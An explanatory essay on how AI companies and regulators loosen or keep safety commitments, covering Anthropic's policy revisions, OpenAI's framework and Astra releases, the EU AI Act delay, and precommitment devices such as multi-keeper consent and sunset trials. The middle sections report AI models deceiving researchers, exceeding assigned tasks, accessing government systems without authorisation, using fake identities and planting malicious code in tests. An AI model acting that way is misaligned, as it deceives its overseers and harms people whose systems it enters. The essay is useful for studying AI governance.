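Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with numbered AI Safety Levels, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its best-known promise, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, and Anthropic could always amend the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions in less than three years. The main changes went in both directions:

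| Date | Loosened or dropped | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model, up from three; an ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for models that help states develop weapons |
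| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | The pledge to pause whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review |
| April to July 2026 | Fewer employees see fully unredacted risk reports | Trustees can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic seems to have made some of these changes because of what it learned. For example, it found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic explained that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees mattered less. This argument is reasonable, but the company made it in the same month that it first had to meet the standard.

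The rewrite of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Third, the highest safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach, since a RAND study had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels leniently enough to pass, but had chosen to admit the problem instead. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

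Under the new policy, a model counts as highly capable if, roughly, it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. The pressure to continue would be greatest if a close rival were careless, and Anthropic makes no promise for that situation, though it "would strongly consider" a pause.

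Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In its defence, Anthropic followed its own procedure for amendments and published its reasons. But it dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge had ever forced it to do so, which means the prospect of falling behind was enough to make it abandon the commitment. In the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms at great expense, though the limits at issue there restricted one customer, whereas a pause could have halted the company's main work.

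### OpenAI's framework

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI introduced in December 2023, the company would not release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk was still "critical". The 2025 version applies those ratings to a model's abilities and judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. An internal group recommends what counts as sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how much assurance is required.

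Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version also no longer required OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation. Persuasion had been one of the original framework's four risk categories. Within about a year, AI models were beating champion debaters at persuasion.

At the same time, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If five developers each add a 1% chance of disaster, each can argue that its own 1% makes little difference given the other four, yet together they create a risk of nearly 5%.

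The framework's first Critical model came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra two days later.

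The rating therefore led to expensive safeguards, which is the framework's purpose. But the company that wanted to sell the model also decided what counted as a sufficient safeguard, within 27 days of its first warning. It is unclear how independent the internal check was. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

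### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI then held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation.

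This is good evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also kept its promise to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, though it had made that promise only six weeks earlier.

The temptation to release was smaller than it might have been. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and still had a leading product to sell. A reckless release could have badly damaged the company after several public incidents and a day before a White House meeting on AI safety. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The delay was short, as the company released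 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but objects to a private company making it, because its competitors might choose differently. He also points to the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra used fake identities and planted malicious code in simulated tests. That model was already on sale, and withdrawing a model from customers is harder than withholding a new one.

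OpenAI seems to want firmer rules. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved the model, argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So far these are proposals, and nobody could enforce them against OpenAI.

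### The European Union's postponement

Legislators can also postpone safety rules they have already passed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and a European Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause". That November the Commission proposed a delay. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment delaying the duties took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

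Supporters of the delay pointed to practical problems. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had not finished them on time. Several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Without the delay, a small company might have had to spend heavily on guessing what the law required, or keep a useful product off the market.

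Opponents, including many civil rights groups, replied that people would keep losing jobs, loans and benefits to faulty systems for at least another 16 months. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change them significantly, so a delay lets more products avoid the duties. Industry experts also help write the standards, so companies could benefit from delays they had helped cause.

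Kydland and Prescott's argument also counts against the postponement, because companies that prepared on time spent money that their less diligent competitors saved. Next time, more companies will expect a postponement and fail to prepare, which will strengthen the case for postponing again. In the Commission's favour, the same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, and changing the law took eight months of public debate and votes, whereas Anthropic's leaders could rewrite their policy without asking anyone outside the company.

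### Conditions written beforehand

The people responsible for a restriction could write down in advance what evidence would justify lifting it. Medical researchers similarly register a trial and name its main outcome before it starts, which stops them from measuring twenty things and reporting the one that improved by chance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 showed a benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of 25 published later, when registration had become standard, showed one. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, since it left less room for new treatments to improve results.

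Researchers often depart from their registered plans anyway. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that 58 had reported their outcomes incorrectly. For AI, the conditions may also go out of date, or a test may give an unclear result, as Anthropic found with biology. The keepers of the restrictions should therefore decide beforehand how to treat an ambiguous result. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, but later cited the ambiguity as a reason to change the policy.

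### Authority without a stake

Independent central banks are the best-known answer to the problem Kydland and Prescott described. A government that has promised low inflation can briefly raise employment by breaking its promise once workers have agreed their wages. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages, so prices rise without any lasting gain in jobs. Many countries have therefore let unelected officials set interest rates. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. Voters who hate inflation may have caused both the independence and the low inflation, so the comparison does not prove that independence alone lowers inflation.

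A politician who appoints officials may also be able to dismiss them. President Erdoğan of Turkey removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. A board's authority also failed to hold at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, most of whose members held no shares, dismissed Sam Altman for a lack of candour. The board had the legal authority to do this, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have destroyed the company. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

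However, officials who have no stake in a cure may be slow to approve it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, has a narrower role. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for outside reviewers, and needs its consent to go ahead if the case for doing so rests largely on risks that rivals create anyway. The board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself.

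### Consent of several parties

Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile. Nobody has ever launched one without authorization, but that may be because nobody has tried. There is better evidence from hospitals, which often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug. A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The second nurse often knows what the first concluded, and then tends to see the same thing.

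A shared influence can matter more than the number of keepers. Suppose three keepers must all agree to a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving way, but there is also a 5% chance that something leads all three to give way at once, such as a news report about a dying child. The chance of release rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and adding more keepers of the same kind barely lowers it. Requiring unanimity also blocks 27% of justified requests if each keeper independently refuses one in ten of them. A company would do better to choose two or three people with different training and employers, and have each record a decision before hearing the others.

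### Waiting periods

Some US states make people wait several days for a handgun. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that these laws reduce gun homicides by about 17%, presumably because some buyers calm down. A wait would also help a keeper if the danger were excitement or a persuasive conversation. When researchers checked months later, most of AI's effect on people's opinions had faded.

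A waiting period is much less effective when the benefit is still available at the end. In the medical case, 137 more people would have died each day, and campaigners would have had time to organise. Waiting periods are also easy to shorten if their only purpose is to allow a check. The US Congress imposed a five-day wait for handguns in 1994 and let it lapse in 1998, when a computer could check buyers' records almost instantly. A keeper should therefore use the wait to run tests that could change the decision, and record any calming effect as a separate reason for it.

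### Trials that end by default

A trial release of an AI system protects people best if it ends automatically unless someone decides to continue it. Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city centre from January to July 2006, then switched the charge off. Traffic fell by about a fifth during the trial and rose again afterwards. In September, having seen the city with and without the charge, residents narrowly voted to bring it back, although most had opposed it before the trial.

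Temporary measures often become permanent without such a comparison. The USA PATRIOT Act gave investigators new powers after the September 2001 attacks, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent. By then the agencies relied on the powers, and a legislator who let them lapse would have taken the blame for the next attack.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities from most users and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. A staged release cannot protect against a model that copies itself elsewhere on the first day.

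### Independent accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but does not make rules or punish anyone. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise regulators as well as companies. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, with investigators who publish their findings in full. They also want companies to answer safety staff's objections in writing and pass those objections to people outside the management chain under pressure to release.

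The NTSB reports that companies and regulators have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, but the rest can take decades. After a collision in 1969, it first called for trains to have automatic braking. Congress required the technology only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and set a deadline of 2015. As the deadline approached, the railways warned that they would have to stop services, and Congress gave them until 2018, with extensions to 2020. In December 2017 a speeding train without the system derailed in Washington State and killed three people.

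Investigators also depend on politicians for their jobs and on companies for information. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025. Jackson notes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The US government is developing a process for AI safeguards, but Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reports that many details remain confidential. A major NTSB investigation also takes a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. Finally, investigators cannot learn from an accident if nobody is left who can investigate it.

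### Rules that bend and rules that cannot

All these remedies face the same objection. A rule with no exceptions will sometimes be wrong, and people will die because of it. But if someone has the power to make exceptions, everyone who wants the benefit can pressure that person.

Suppose the people responsible for a restriction receive 100 requests to lift it early, 10 of which deserve approval. Under a rule with no exceptions, they refuse all 100 and make 10 mistakes. With complete discretion, they approve the 10 but also wrongly approve 30 others. The rule is better if a wrong approval does more than a third as much harm as a wrong refusal.

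The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a partial commitment, which can be overridden but only with difficulty, can do better than either an unbendable rule or no commitment. Britain's central bank works this way. The Treasury can take control of interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances", but must put its order before Parliament, and no government used the power in the arrangement's first 25 years. If a similar override let through 8 of the 10 good requests and 3 of the 90 bad ones, it would be better than the unbendable rule unless wrongly giving way did more than about 2.7 times the harm of wrongly refusing. For a filter that engineers can switch back on, the harms might well be comparable, so the rule should bend. For an irreversible step that could kill millions, wrongly giving way might do thousands of times more harm, so the unbendable rule is better even though people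 would die as a result.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a weaker rule when it is already in force. If companies applied stricter rules at once but waited six months before applying weaker ones, employees, customers and legislators would have time to object. A company facing a real emergency could ask a regulator to shorten the wait.

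### A plan for the medical company

The medical company should make its plan before the system finds a cure. It would write down which tests the system must pass before it may operate a laboratory, and treat an unclear result as a failure. It would give an outside trust control of the network connection, because a chief executive who could plug in the cable could ignore any policy. Three people would have to agree to the connection: a doctor who treats the disease, a specialist in dangerous pathogens and an engineer who tests AI systems for another organization. The first connection would be to a laboratory that cannot handle live viruses, and would end after three months unless all three people renewed it. Outside investigators would examine any incident and publish their findings.

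None of this should delay the treatment itself, because the reviewers could still send the design to ordinary laboratories. If those laboratories saved 45,000 of the 50,000 lives a year, keeping the system restricted would lead to about 14 deaths a day instead of 137. A 90-day wait for tests would then lead to about 1,230 deaths instead of 12,330, and the three keepers would find it much easier to keep the restrictions in place.

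The plan could still fail if the company ran out of money. A buyer would want the system connected quickly, and a bankruptcy court might treat the trust's control as an obstacle to a good price. The company could set aside a year's running costs, and the regulator could attach the conditions to the system's licence so that they bind any new owner. A government that wanted the cures badly enough could change the licence, but it would have to do so publicly.
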